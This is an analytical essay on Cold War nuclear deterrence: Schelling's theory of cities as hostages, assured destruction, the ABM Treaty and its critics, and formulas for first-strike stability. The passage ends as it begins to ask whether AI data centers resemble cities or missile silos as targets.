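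## Why were exposed cities thought to keep the peace?

General LeMay wanted to strike Soviet airfields first because bombers destroyed on the ground could not reach their targets. No one would have the same motive to strike Leningrad first, because destroying the city would leave the Soviet missiles intact. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who had worked at RAND, built this difference between attacking weapons and attacking cities into a theory of how two hostile powers could avoid war, and parts of that theory became American policy.

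### Schelling's argument

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book first published in 1960, took for granted that the United States and the Soviet Union could each obliterate the other. He thought this settled very little. In a Western gunfight either man can kill the other, but the one who shoots first usually lives, so each has a reason to draw and knows that the other has it too. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing. Schelling wanted to give the superpowers that assurance, and he reasoned as follows:

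1. A country deters a surprise attack only with the weapons that would survive it. Two hundred bombers that are safe may be worth as much as 2,000 that have a 10 percent chance of surviving.
2. A sensible attacker would therefore aim at those weapons, because only their destruction could save him from retaliation.
3. A weapon that can find and destroy the enemy's missiles and bombers is most useful to the side that fires first. Its owner has a reason to hurry, and an enemy who sees it has a reason to hurry more.
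4. A weapon that can hurt only people does nothing to reduce retaliation. Its owner gains nothing by firing first and, if the weapon is safe, loses nothing by waiting.
5. The balance is therefore most stable when both sides have well-protected weapons that are good only for killing civilians, and when both sides' civilians remain within reach.

Schelling knew this reasoning sounded strange. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) wrote that "inhumane" weapons "acquire virtue" because they tempt neither side to strike first. The same logic led him to a suggestion by Bernard Brodie, another RAND strategist, that bombs meant for retaliation should perhaps be as dirty as possible, so that an enemy would fear even the few that got through. He also thought the US Navy should search hard for a way to detect Soviet submarines, while everyone hoped the search would fail.

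Under the theory, the value of a defense also depended on what it protected. A defense that would fail to stop one large bomb half the time is a poor one for Chicago. It might be more than enough for a bomber base, because the attacker has to destroy nearly all of the bombers to keep the defender from having as many as it needs.

Schelling found a case in which more missiles were safer than fewer. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target. If the attacker fires *n* missiles at each of the defender's *N*, then *N* × 0.5^*n* survive on average.

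| Defender's missiles | Missiles the attacker must fire to leave just 100 | Attackers per defender |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1 |
| 400 | 800 | 2 |
| 800 | 2,400 | 3 |

At the higher numbers, neither side can make a first strike succeed by hiding a few dozen extra missiles. Larger numbers help in Schelling's example because each missile is a separate target. RAND found that extra bombers added almost no retaliation, but those bombers would have shared bases, so one Soviet missile could destroy many of them. Schelling called his example greatly simplified, and it stopped describing the real arsenals once a single missile could carry several warheads.

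Schelling set other limits on the theory. Most weapons can be used both to strike first and to retaliate, so a treaty could not simply ban first-strike weapons. He thought negotiators might do better to start with exposed weapons, even though it would be odd to insist that the Russians cover theirs. Inspection could also backfire. Hurricane winds had once grounded a very large share of the B-36 bombers on which American retaliation then depended, and a Soviet inspector there could have reported this weakness. Schelling said he was discussing only a major surprise attack. A government deciding whether to shelter its people also had to consider limited wars and mischief by third parties.

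### What makes a good hostage

Schelling thought only the scale of the arrangement was new. Kings like Francis I had to hand over their hostages, but missiles could threaten an enemy's families in their own homes, so the balance of terror amounted to "a total exchange of all conceivable hostages." No court could punish a superpower for breaking its word, and Schelling thought hostages might be the only way for such enemies to strike a bargain.

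Economists later worked out what makes a hostage effective. Oliver Williamson studied how companies make promises that the law cannot fully enforce. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) treated this as a problem of posting hostages, and he developed the model in his 1985 book *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*. In the model, a supplier must buy special tools before it can fill an order, and the customer may cancel.

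In an invented example of the model, the tools cost $10 and the product costs another $30 to make. The customer will learn only later what the product is worth to him, and every value from $0 to $100 is equally likely. If he can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge $50 to break even, and the customer buys half the time. If he posts a $10 bond that the supplier keeps when he cancels, the price falls to $40. He then buys whenever the product is worth more than $30 to him, which is 70 percent of the time, and his average gain rises from $12.50 to $14.50.

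The supplier would like to have the $10, however, so it may do shoddy work or find some technicality to make the customer cancel and forfeit the bond. Williamson therefore advised a king who loves his two daughters equally, and must give one as a hostage to show good faith, to give the ugly one. Her captors will be less inclined to find an excuse for keeping her. Parisi (2017), in a dictionary of law and economics, uses the same feature to distinguish a hostage from collateral. Borrower and lender both value collateral, while a hostage matters to the giver and is worth little or nothing to the taker. Williamson noted that an ugly hostage is of limited use in business because it cannot compensate a supplier for its losses. This hardly matters in nuclear deterrence, where nobody expects compensation.

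A more serious difficulty is that a captor may have no reason to kill the hostage once the threat has failed. A set of economics study notes dismisses Williamson's article on the ground that a captor will kill the hostage or return it depending on which benefits him at the time, whatever anyone promised. In nuclear terms, once Soviet missiles had destroyed Chicago, burning Leningrad would bring nobody back and might lead the Soviets to destroy New York too. Schelling answered that a threat can deter without being certain to be carried out. Leaders whose country is under attack may not be calm or fully in control, and no enemy could safely bet on their restraint. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he wrote that the power to hurt is most successful when held in reserve. His argument persuasively explains why an aggressor would hesitate, but it doesn't show that retaliation would make sense.

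These arguments imply that exposed cities keep the peace only under three conditions. First, each side's retaliatory forces must be able to survive a first strike. If only one side's forces could, the other side's cities would be hostages, and it could not carry out its own threat to retaliate.

The two governments must also care to a similar degree about the people they have left exposed as hostages. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells how King Stephen of England took John Marshal's young son as security for the surrender of a castle in the twelfth century, and John used the delay to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son, and the hammer and anvil to forge more. Stephen could not bring himself to kill him. Some Western strategists feared that Mao Zedong would be like John. In 1957 Mao told communist leaders in Moscow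 that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would survive and the world would become socialist. This may have been bluster, but a government that cares less about its people, or has sheltered more of them, can take more risks.

Finally, killing the hostages must bring no military gain. Most cities nearly meet this condition, but a capital does not, because it contains the people who would order the retaliation. Destroying Moscow or Washington in the first minutes of a war might prevent a response or at least confuse it, so a capital is partly a hostage and partly a first-strike target.

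### From "no cities" to assured destruction

Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in 1961, at first wanted to spare cities. In *The No-Cities Doctrine*, a graduation speech at the University of Michigan in June, McNamara (1962) said that if the Soviet Union attacked the NATO alliance, the United States should try to destroy Soviet forces and leave civilians alone. It would hold enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet society, which would give Moscow "the strongest imaginable incentive to refrain from striking our own cities." Soviet cities would still be hostages under this plan, but their purpose would be to secure Soviet restraint during a war.

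In the same speech, McNamara warned America's allies, chiefly France, that a small national force aimed at Soviet cities might be vulnerable on the ground, like the parked bombers. If Moscow thought the force's owner was likely to use it independently, the force would be "inviting a pre-emptive first strike."

The no-cities plan had the same weakness on a larger scale. Missiles aimed at Soviet missiles work best if they hit before the Soviet missiles launch, so Moscow had reason to see the plan as preparation for a first strike. The plan also set no obvious limit on how many missiles the United States would need, since each new Soviet missile was another target. According to an editor's note to an abridged text, *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech*, his remarks caused a furor, partly because people feared that a war with rules would be easier to start. By 1963, according to *Assured Destruction*,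 a chapter of *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, McNamara had moved abruptly from avoiding cities to threatening them.

McNamara defined the new standard, assured destruction, in a Department of Defense memorandum, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. It meant the ability to destroy the Soviet Union and China "as viable societies" even after a well-planned surprise attack on American forces. He wrote that nobody could say precisely how much destruction that required, but he thought it reasonable to assume that killing a quarter of the Soviet population, about 55 million people, and destroying more than two-thirds of the country's industry would be enough.

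Later the criterion became 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period, drawing on a book by two of McNamara's former analysts, calls it a judgment by the secretary that the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted. The analysts estimated what retaliation with warheads of about one megaton would do:

| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
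|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 percent (about 37 million people) | 59 percent |
| 200 | 21 percent | 72 percent |

Above that, each extra warhead added less and less, which is largely why the criterion was set where it was. William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's advisers, recalled that McNamara kept asking for a ceiling on the number of weapons, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* describes the percentages as arbitrary assumptions made to supply one. They didn't come from any study of what Soviet leaders feared. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech in San Francisco, McNamara (1967) told the public that 400 warheads would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry, at a time when the weapons on alert alone numbered more than 2,200.

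The 1966–70 memorandum also set out the economic case against defending cities. McNamara called such defense damage limitation and did not reject it in principle. He was considering a missile defense, Nike-X, that would have cost between $8 billion and $24 billion depending on how many cities it covered. But he expected the Soviet Union to respond to any defense by building more missiles, possibly because it saw the defense as a threat to its ability to retaliate. If the United States tried to protect 80 percent or more of its people, he thought the Soviets could offset the added protection for substantially less than the Americans had spent on it.

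In a later paper, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara observed that the Soviets seemed to see American forces as a possible first-strike threat, just as Americans saw Soviet forces. The Soviets were putting new missiles in dispersed silos, and he wanted American planners to take account of Moscow's interest in a protected force. Schelling had argued that an enemy who feels safe from a first strike has less reason to launch one.

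### The ABM Treaty

Many people, including the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, thought a treaty to limit defenses was absurd. When Johnson and McNamara proposed limits on missile defenses to him at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, he replied that defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones were not.

The strongest answer to Kosygin is that a country that defends its cities might gain by striking first, when neither side would have gained before. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each side has 1,000 warheads and one side builds a defense that can stop 100. Against a full attack the defense is nearly useless, because 900 warheads get through. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 90 percent of the enemy's weapons, the enemy has only 100 left to fire back, and the defense can stop them all. The enemy would notice that the defense might be strong enough for a country that attacks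 first, even though it is too weak to protect one that waits.

Washington did not follow this logic consistently. McNamara ended his San Francisco speech by announcing a light missile defense, mainly against China, which had no long-range missiles yet. Residents of Chicago, Seattle and other cities protested the placement of nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. In 1969 President Nixon moved most of the system to the missile fields and renamed it Safeguard. It now defended weapons rather than people, in line with Schelling's argument. Wohlstetter also campaigned for Safeguard.

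Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972. Its main terms were these:

- Neither country would defend its whole territory against strategic missiles, or lay the base for such a defense.
- Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each.
- Neither would develop, test or deploy defenses based at sea, in the air or in space, or on mobile launchers on land.
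- New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide defense.
- Each side would check the other with its own satellites and other technical means, and neither would interfere with them.
- Either could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

A protocol signed in July 1974 cut the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defense of Moscow. The United States chose to defend the missile silos near Grand Forks, North Dakota. In October 1975, a day after that site became fully operational, the House of Representatives voted to close it because its few interceptors could do little against the growing number of Soviet warheads. For the next quarter century, American cities had no defense against missiles.

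The choice of sites largely fits the theory, because defending silos protects retaliation, and so does defending a capital from which leaders would order it. But 100 interceptors also gave Muscovites slight protection that no American city had. The Soviet Union's one significant violation was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. American satellites found it under construction in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that it violated the treaty and agreed to take it down. The radar would not have made a national defense by itself, and the Americans found it years before it could have worked. Missile defenses are large and slow to build, so each side could be fairly sure that the other's cities were still exposed.

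The treaty's supporters had also hoped it would slow the buildup of offensive weapons, but it didn't do so quickly. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers, but both sides kept adding warheads for more than a decade. The most one can say is that the buildup might have been larger if each side had also needed to overwhelm a defense.

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which ended on June 13, 2002. He argued that the Cold War was over and that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against attacks by terrorists or "rogue states," the kind of danger Schelling had left out of his theory. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. Russia dropped out of START II, a treaty that would have banned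 land-based missiles with multiple warheads. In 2018 Putin unveiled several weapons designed to get past missile defenses and said they were a response to the withdrawal. There was no crisis in 2002, which suggests that a few dozen interceptors mattered little against thousands of warheads. Moscow worried more about the defenses that might follow.

### The objections

Donald Brennan, a mathematician at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, popularized the acronym MAD in the *New York Times* in May 1971 to mock the idea. He granted that the superpowers could destroy each other and that this might be hard to change, but he thought it perverse to make it a goal, let alone to sign a treaty preserving it. He believed a government's first duty was to keep its own people alive, and he wanted the superpowers to limit offensive weapons and allow defenses.

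McNamara's point about costs is a good reply to Brennan only if the other side remains free to build more missiles. If both sides had agreed to deep cuts in offensive weapons, city defenses might have saved many lives. But while offensive forces were shrinking and defenses were growing, each side would have come closer to being able to strike first and survive. Brennan's goal was reasonable, but there was no sign in 1972 of a safe way to reach it.

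Fred Iklé, a former RAND analyst who soon became head of the US arms control agency, objected to the morality of the policy in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1973. He wrote that it rested on the mass killing of hostages, which people had condemned since the Dark Ages, and that its technical vocabulary dulled the horror. He also argued that deterrence works on leaders who calculate, but a nuclear war might start through an accident, a mutiny or a madman. In such a case, a policy that promises to kill tens of millions of people would only make the outcome worse. He wanted forces that did not have to fire quickly and plans that did not aim at populations.

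The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky answered him in the same magazine that October. He argued that the hostage relationship was a physical fact that no change of doctrine could alter. Nuclear weapons are so destructive, and so many military and industrial targets lie near towns, that even a war aimed only at those targets would kill enormous numbers of civilians. His argument is convincing about 1973, but it is a weaker defense of the ABM Treaty, because people don't usually need a treaty to preserve a physical fact.

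The moral argument did not depend on technology. Paul Ramsey, a theologian at Princeton, asked his readers to imagine that a town had ended reckless driving by tying babies to the front bumpers of cars. He thought the town would have done wrong even if nobody died. Michael Walzer replied in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that the people of Moscow and New York led ordinary lives and suffered nothing like what the babies would. He still thought the threat to kill them was immoral, and defended it only as a necessity that governments should be trying to escape. Whether one sides with Ramsey or Walzer depends on whether it is wrong to threaten a wrong act that one hopes never to commit, which nuclear strategy cannot settle.

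Wohlstetter's work had shown why weapons needed protection, but he never accepted the other half of the theory. In RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959), he and Henry Rowen asked whether it was enough to aim only at cities and guarantee, say, 10 million Russian dead, or whether the country should also prepare to limit the damage if deterrence failed. RAND's *Critique of a Brookings Agenda for the Nation on Military Strategy* complained that phrases such as "assured destruction capability" were full of ambiguities. Wohlstetter presumably wrote it, since its author claimed to have invented the distinction between first and second strikes.

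In *Commentary* in 1983, he was blunter, criticizing both the Catholic bishops, who had just condemned attacks on civilians while conditionally accepting deterrence, and the strategists who relied on threats against cities. He argued that a president might not carry out a threat if doing so meant national suicide, and that an enemy might see this, especially if it had attacked only an ally or some military bases. He thought more accurate missiles with smaller warheads would let the United States threaten military targets and kill far fewer bystanders, making the threat both more believable and more decent.

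But accuracy also made the silos vulnerable. Schelling thought that missiles precise enough to hit Soviet weapons and spare Soviet civilians were the most likely to start a war, because their owner does best by firing first. Wohlstetter replied that a country can protect its forces well enough to remove the temptation to fire first on both sides, and for submarines this was probably right. The remaining question is whether the greater danger is an enemy who doubts a suicidal threat or one who panics at accurate missiles. The political scientist Robert Jervis, one of the best-known defenders of MAD, thought that doubts about the threat mattered little, since no Soviet leader could be confident that a nuclear war would stay limited.

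### Did Washington believe it?

Assured destruction was never the whole of American policy. In his 1966–70 memorandum, McNamara also gave the strategic forces the task of attacking Soviet weapons at their launch sites. In 1974 President Nixon ordered planners to prepare limited strikes, and in 1980 President Carter put more emphasis on targeting Soviet forces and leaders. Throughout, American war plans contained far more military targets than cities.

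In articles from 2015 and 2017, the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long describe how the United States spent decades and large sums trying to find the Soviet forces that were supposed to be safe. This was in effect a search for the loophole that Schelling hoped neither side would find. The navy listened for missile submarines with networks of microphones on the seabed and followed them with its own submarines, while intelligence agencies worked on locating mobile missiles. The results were often better than the public knew.

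Supporters of the theory can answer that looking for a way to escape retaliation is not the same as finding one. Nobody has shown that an American president ever believed he could strike first without suffering retaliation, and in crises all of them behaved as if they could not. This is true, and it is the best evidence that exposed cities restrained leaders. But the two superpowers had many other reasons to avoid war, including the memory of the Second World War, and the Cold War is only a single case.

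The theory's first condition, retaliation that survives, was also shakier in Moscow than it looked from Washington. Green and Long found that Soviet officials were quite worried about whether their forces and command system would survive. Soviet leaders were not confident they could strike back after an attack on the Kremlin, and in the mid-1980s they brought into service Perimeter, a system that could send launch orders to the missile force even if an American strike had killed the people authorized to give them. The other conditions were in dispute as well. Soviet leaders spent heavily on shelters, and in the mid-1970s a committee of the U.S. Congress asked why the administration proposed to cut American civil defense by about 25 percent if the Soviets were ahead. The CIA concluded in 1978 that the shelters were unlikely to make Moscow bolder.

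## How can one calculate whether an exposed asset tempts a first strike?

Soviet leaders doubted that they could strike back, and an American general had Soviet airfields watched for massing bombers. Each side was guessing at the other's intentions. Schelling described this problem in the late 1950s with a story about a burglar. A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the man is about to shoot, or that the man expects the burglar to shoot, and either of them may fire in self-defense at someone who meant no harm.

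### Does fear feed on itself?

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, tried to establish whether each side's fear of the other's fear would turn a small chance that either attacks for reasons of its own into a large chance of attack.

He gave each side 1 point if neither attacks and 0 if both attack at once. A side that attacks alone gets h points, and its victim loses h. If h is 0.5, both sides prefer peace to even a successful surprise attack. He then added a known chance, P, that the other side will attack without good reason, because of an accident, an irrational leader or a hidden preference for war. A side that attacks can then expect h(1 − P) points, while a side that waits can expect (1 − P) − hP. Waiting is better as long as

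P < 1 − h

With h at 0.5, each side can tolerate up to a 50 percent chance that the other will attack for no good reason.

Schelling found no multiplier in this game. If P is below the limit for both sides, neither attacks on purpose, and the only danger of war comes from an accident or a madman. If P is even slightly above the limit for one side, its rival attacks to forestall it, and since both can foresee this, both attack. Schelling reasoned that if the basic danger isn't enough to make the man shoot the burglar, the burglar need not worry that the man will shoot out of fear, so longer chains of suspicion can't start.

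Fear does multiply if it makes people more likely to fire without deciding to. When a nervous man confronts a burglar, his finger tightens on the trigger, the burglar sees it and grows nervous too, and each makes the other worse. Schelling thought that a calculating government could end up in the same spiral through its warning system. Radar operators may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly tell its operators to require less evidence before reporting one. This raises the risk of a false alarm, which makes the government more dangerous to its rival and gives the rival reason to lower its own standard of evidence.

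Both governments might be better off if they agreed to demand more evidence, but neither could verify that the other was complying, because no inspector can see how long a president will wait to be sure. Schelling suggested that they change their equipment instead. Two business partners who don't quite trust each other can put two padlocks on the vault, and if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Similarly, a rich country might gain by paying for its enemy's warning system or by visibly giving up some of its own ability to attack by surprise.

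### A threshold for striking first

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, asked in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) how likely a Soviet leader would have to consider an American attack before he preferred to strike first. He called this probability the "critical risk." The illustration below is a special case of his formula, but the symbols and numbers are this report's own.

Two rivals are in the same position, and each has an exposed asset. Peace is worth 0 to both of them, and three quantities describe everything else:

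- L is what a state loses in a full attack on its asset.
- G is what the state gains when its rival suffers such an attack.
- r is the strength, from 0 to 1, with which the victim of a first strike can hit back.

If the state strikes first, it gains G from the rival's loss and loses rL to a counterattack of strength r, for a total of G − rL. If the rival strikes first, the state loses L and gains rG by hitting back at strength r, for a total of rG − L.

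Usually both results are negative, so the state would prefer peace. But suppose it thinks there is a chance p that the rival will attack. Waiting then has an expected value of p(rG − L), while striking first is worth G − rL for certain. Striking is better when

p > (rL − G) / (L − rG)

A state has reason to strike first if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is greater than the loss from striking first divided by the loss from letting the rival strike first. Similarly, someone who can pay $20 to avoid a possible loss of $100 should pay if the chance of the loss is more than 20 percent.

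The two nuclear precedents come out very differently. Take L as 100 and G as 0 in both.

For cities backed by well-protected missiles, r is 1, because a first strike on the cities leaves all the missiles usable for retaliation. A government that strikes first loses 100, and one that waits loses at most 100, so the threshold is 100 percent. Even a government certain of an attack would gain nothing by striking first.

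For bombers in the open, r might be 0.2, since RAND estimated that a Soviet raid could destroy around four-fifths of the medium bombers. L is still 100 because a country that has lost its bombers is at its enemy's mercy. Striking first means a loss of 20, while waiting risks a loss of 100. The threshold is therefore 20 percent, and in a bad crisis a sober government might well put the chance of attack higher than that.

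Schelling's all-or-none result holds here too. If each side thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other will attack for no good reason, neither strikes. If one side raises its estimate to 25 percent, it strikes, and the other, expecting this, tries to strike first.

### What r and G measure

If r is low, the asset resembles an exposed missile silo. It contains much of its owner's power to retaliate, so destroying it makes the attacker safer. If r is close to 1, that power is elsewhere, for example in submarines at sea. G measures how far the asset is from being a pure hostage.

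The table gives the threshold for several combinations, with L at 100 throughout.

| Strength of the counterattack (r) | G = 0 | G = 10 | G = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| 0.8 | 80 percent | 76 percent | 66 percent |
| 0.5 | 50 percent | 42 percent | 24 percent |
| 0.2 | 20 percent | 10 percent | strikes without any fear of attack |

When r is 1, G has no effect on the threshold as long as G is less than L. The rival's loss is worth the same to a state whether it strikes first or second, so the state has no reason to hurry. In general, the advantage of striking first is (1 − r)(L + G), which is zero for the protected missiles and 80 for the bombers. When r is less than 1, increasing G lowers the threshold.

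In the bottom right corner, G is larger than rL. The state gains 30 and loses 20 by striking first, so it comes out 10 ahead even if it is certain that the rival would never attack. This is the preventive case, the only one in which reassurance doesn't help. A rival can calm a government that fears attack by opening its airfields to inspection, but that doesn't remove the expected gain from striking first.

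The United States was closest to this position in the late 1940s, when the Soviet Union had few or no atomic bombs and r was near zero. John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, argued seriously and persistently for a preventive war (The India Forum, 2025). President Truman never took that advice, and the threat of an unprovoked first strike lost its credibility once Moscow could retaliate.

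A decline in the value of peace can also create the preventive motive. Ellsberg pointed out that a government may come to see waiting as harmful if it is losing a limited war, its alliances are failing or its people are in revolt. If peace is worth −10 instead of 0, the threshold for the exposed bombers falls from 20 percent to 11 percent. For Japan in 1941, with its oil cut off, the value of peace probably mattered more than the fear of being attacked.

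### How large was r in practice?

*The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War* suggests a way to estimate r. It charts the damage the United States could do to the Soviet Union by striking first and the damage it could still do after absorbing a full attack on its forces. Dividing the second by the first gives r. The chart labels 1953 to 1961 a "delicate balance" and dates mutual deterrence from 1968.

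The comparison should be in damage, not weapons, because McNamara's analysts found that each extra warhead did less damage than the one before. By their estimates, an attack that destroyed half of a 200-warhead force would leave r at about 0.8 if damage is measured by industry, or 0.7 if it is measured by population. A country with thousands of warheads could lose most of them and still have an r close to 1.

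But RAND's 1956 model, in which few of the surviving bombers were ready to fight, would put r below 0.1. The 0.2 in the illustration could be too high or too low. Anyone using the formula has to justify their value of r, and the real disagreement between Wohlstetter and the advocates of minimum deterrence was about that value.

Real rivals are also seldom alike. Ellsberg's example was the exposed American missiles in Europe, which Wohlstetter had already warned might make the balance less stable. Suppose, with invented figures, that striking first would cost the Soviet Union 40 and that an American first strike would cost it 100, so its threshold is a 40 percent chance of such a strike. The new missiles would raise the cost of an American first strike to, say, 160. They would add almost nothing to American retaliation, because a Soviet first strike would destroy them, so striking first might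 cost the Soviets 42. The threshold would fall to 26 percent, making Moscow more likely to attack in a crisis.

Soviet leaders would also have more reason to expect an American first strike, so their estimate of p would rise as their threshold fell. Ellsberg thought protected weapons would have the opposite effect, because a missile in a submarine adds much more to retaliation than to a surprise attack.

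### The RAND stability index

American analysts began looking for a single measure of stability in the 1950s. *Stability*, a top-secret paper from 1958, used a mathematical model of missile attacks and retaliation to judge whether proposed inspection systems would protect against surprise attack. The best-known measure came from Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general at RAND, and his colleague David Thaler.

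In a memoir that RAND published in 2008, Kent objected to the usual analysis, which compared the Soviet Union's loss from starting a nuclear war with its loss from doing nothing. Since a few hundred American warheads would be a catastrophe and doing nothing meant no loss, deterrence always looked safe. Kent thought that leaders in a crisis would compare going first with going second. The loss from waiting was then the loss from going second multiplied by the chance that the other side would attack. He credited the idea to Schelling.

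RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, the report that Kent and Thaler wrote in 1989, defined such stability as a condition in which neither superpower thinks that the other's forces give it a motive to strike first. Their index can be written as

Index = (C1 / C2) for the United States × (C1 / C2) for the Soviet Union

C1 is a country's cost if it strikes first, and C2 is its cost if it strikes second. The cost includes the damage the country suffers, plus a smaller amount for whatever part of the enemy's society and industry the country leaves undamaged. An index of 1 means neither side gains by striking first, and an index close to 0 means at least one side gains a great deal.

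Each ratio closely resembles the threshold above, which also divides the cost of going first by the cost of going second. When G is 0, both ratios equal r, so the index is r squared, which is 1 for cities with protected missiles and 0.04 for exposed bombers.

To find the costs, Kent worked out how much of the enemy's force each side could destroy, and how many of its own weapons that would take. An attacker would first strike submarines in port, the most rewarding targets, then bombers on the ground, then missiles in silos. As a last resort, it would bombard stretches of ocean or sky where submarines or escaping bombers might be. Each step used up some of the attacker's weapons and destroyed fewer of the victim's than the one before, until it made more sense to stop. The weapons each side had left then determined how much damage it could do to the other's cities and industry.

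Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) used an earlier version of this method in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* and found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the day. They also found that cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability and might reduce it, because how a country based its weapons mattered more. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, still judged stability to be robust, and concluded that a nationwide missile defense on either side would generally erode it. Canavan, in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, compared costs in a similar way and found, in agreement with the silo arithmetic, that stability improves when missiles carry fewer warheads or when each warhead is less likely to destroy its target.

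These results came a few years after the alarm over the "window of vulnerability." They support the view that the alarm was exaggerated, because submarines at sea kept r high whatever happened to the silos.

The index compares striking first with striking second but compares neither with peace. This omission hardly mattered for the superpowers but could matter elsewhere. Suppose r is 0.5 and G is 60. A state that strikes first suffers 50 and destroys all of its rival's asset, so its cost is 50. A state that strikes second suffers 100 and leaves half of the rival's asset standing, which adds 30, so its cost is 130. The ratio is 0.38 and the index is about 0.15, so the situation looks safer than the one with the exposed bombers. Yet the attacker gains 60 and loses 50, so it has reason to strike even if it does not fear an attack. Kent and Thaler could reasonably ignore this, because no one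 in 1989 supposed that Moscow or Washington would prefer a nuclear war to peace.

### When a crisis can slide into a first strike

The threshold gives the level of fear at which a government will strike, but not the source of that fear. Robert Powell, a political scientist who specialized in game theory, addressed this gap in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989). He accepted that a first-strike advantage can be dangerous even when retaliation would be terrible, because a government that thinks war is likely enough may see preemption as its least bad option. But he showed that some games remain completely stable even though both players would do better going first than second, and he identified four general conditions that guarantee this stability.

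A small addition to the bomber example suggests how such stability is possible. Suppose each side has a third choice, which is to back down and end the crisis with a loss of 10 in prestige or territory. Striking first brings a loss of 20, so a government would rather back down than attack, however frightened it becomes. If both sides know this about each other, neither expects a deliberate attack, and the fear that would have pushed them over the threshold never builds up, even though the bombers are as exposed as before.

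An advantage in going first is therefore not enough to cause a slide into war. Backing down must also be worse than striking first, as it seemed to Japan's leaders in 1941, or it must be unsafe. Schelling had noticed that governments are especially unwilling to retreat if doing so leaves them militarily vulnerable for a time. For example, a country whose bombers are dispersed and ready to fly may have to bring them back to crowded bases to show that it wants peace. Protected forces help in a way the threshold doesn't reflect, because their owner can back down more safely.

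### What the arithmetic leaves out

All these calculations need an estimate of p, and nobody has a good one. Hellman, a Stanford engineer who has written about the risk of nuclear war, notes that if deterrence failed at a rate of one in 100 million per year, the risk would be acceptable because it would be comparable to that of an asteroid causing human extinction. At 1 percent a year, a million times higher, a child born today would more likely than not experience a nuclear war. Even that rate is far below the bombers' threshold of 20 percent, so exposed bombers would not tempt anyone to strike first in an ordinary year. But p may jump in a crisis, when leaders have only hours to estimate it.

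Leaders may make this calculation badly. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (RAND, 1989), Paul Davis collected imagined routes to a first strike and compared them with psychological research. Most of the routes involved desperation and fatalism. People ignore small probabilities, see pure malice in an opponent, and resist information that contradicts their beliefs. Davis argued that in a crisis they would dwell on the worst case, where a peacetime analyst would use the average. A leader convinced that war is inevitable has set p at 100 percent and will strike first for any advantage. Davis also saw reasons for optimism. Political leaders are seldom awed by technical calculations, and they care enormously about avoiding the loss of even a small part of their country. But they might have handed some decisions to military commanders whose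 job was to complete a mission.

Schelling included the chance of an accidental launch in his P, and a government can respond to that chance. Making a first strike less attractive doesn't directly prevent an accident, because accidents don't depend on anyone's payoffs, but it may do so indirectly. Ellsberg thought that the worse an attack looked compared with waiting, the more care leaders would take to prevent false alarms and unauthorized launches.

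The formula also leaves out moral restraint. Some governments would refuse to strike first even at p = 100 percent, and their restraint also changes the other side's calculation. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, said in 1957 that American reluctance to strike first was a military disadvantage but also helped to prevent war, since a Kremlin that knew about it had less to fear. This effect depended on the Kremlin believing in that reluctance, and LeMay's remark to Sprague would have undone much of it had it reached Moscow.

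Finally, the formula stops after one blow and one reply. Let W be the cost to each side of the war that follows, whoever starts it. The threshold becomes

(rL − G + W) / (L − rG + W)

If W is 100, the threshold for the exposed bombers rises from 20 percent to 60 percent, and if W is 900 it rises to 92 percent. Davis made the same point when he argued that leaders needed constant reminding that even a first strike could not save their country. The worst cost of going second, the loss of the nation, would come either way. W also reduces the preventive motive. With r at 0.2, G at 30 and W at 100, an attack that would gain 10 without W loses 90.

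This probably explains more of the Cold War's restraint than the protection of any particular weapon does. But it depends on leaders expecting the larger war. A government that expected the fighting to end after one exchange, perhaps because the target was remote and few people would die, would set W near zero, and its threshold would fall back to 20 percent.

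## Is an AI data center more like a city or more like a missile silo?

A government might think it could strike a remote data center with a small staff without starting a larger war. Whether the site is more like a city or a silo then depends on what the attacker would gain, which depends on what the chips are doing.

### Four kinds of work

| Work | What the owner loses | What a rival gains | Nearest older parallel |
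|---|---|---|---|
| Serving the civilian economy | Banking, business software, public services, sales | Almost nothing, except perhaps some customers | A city |
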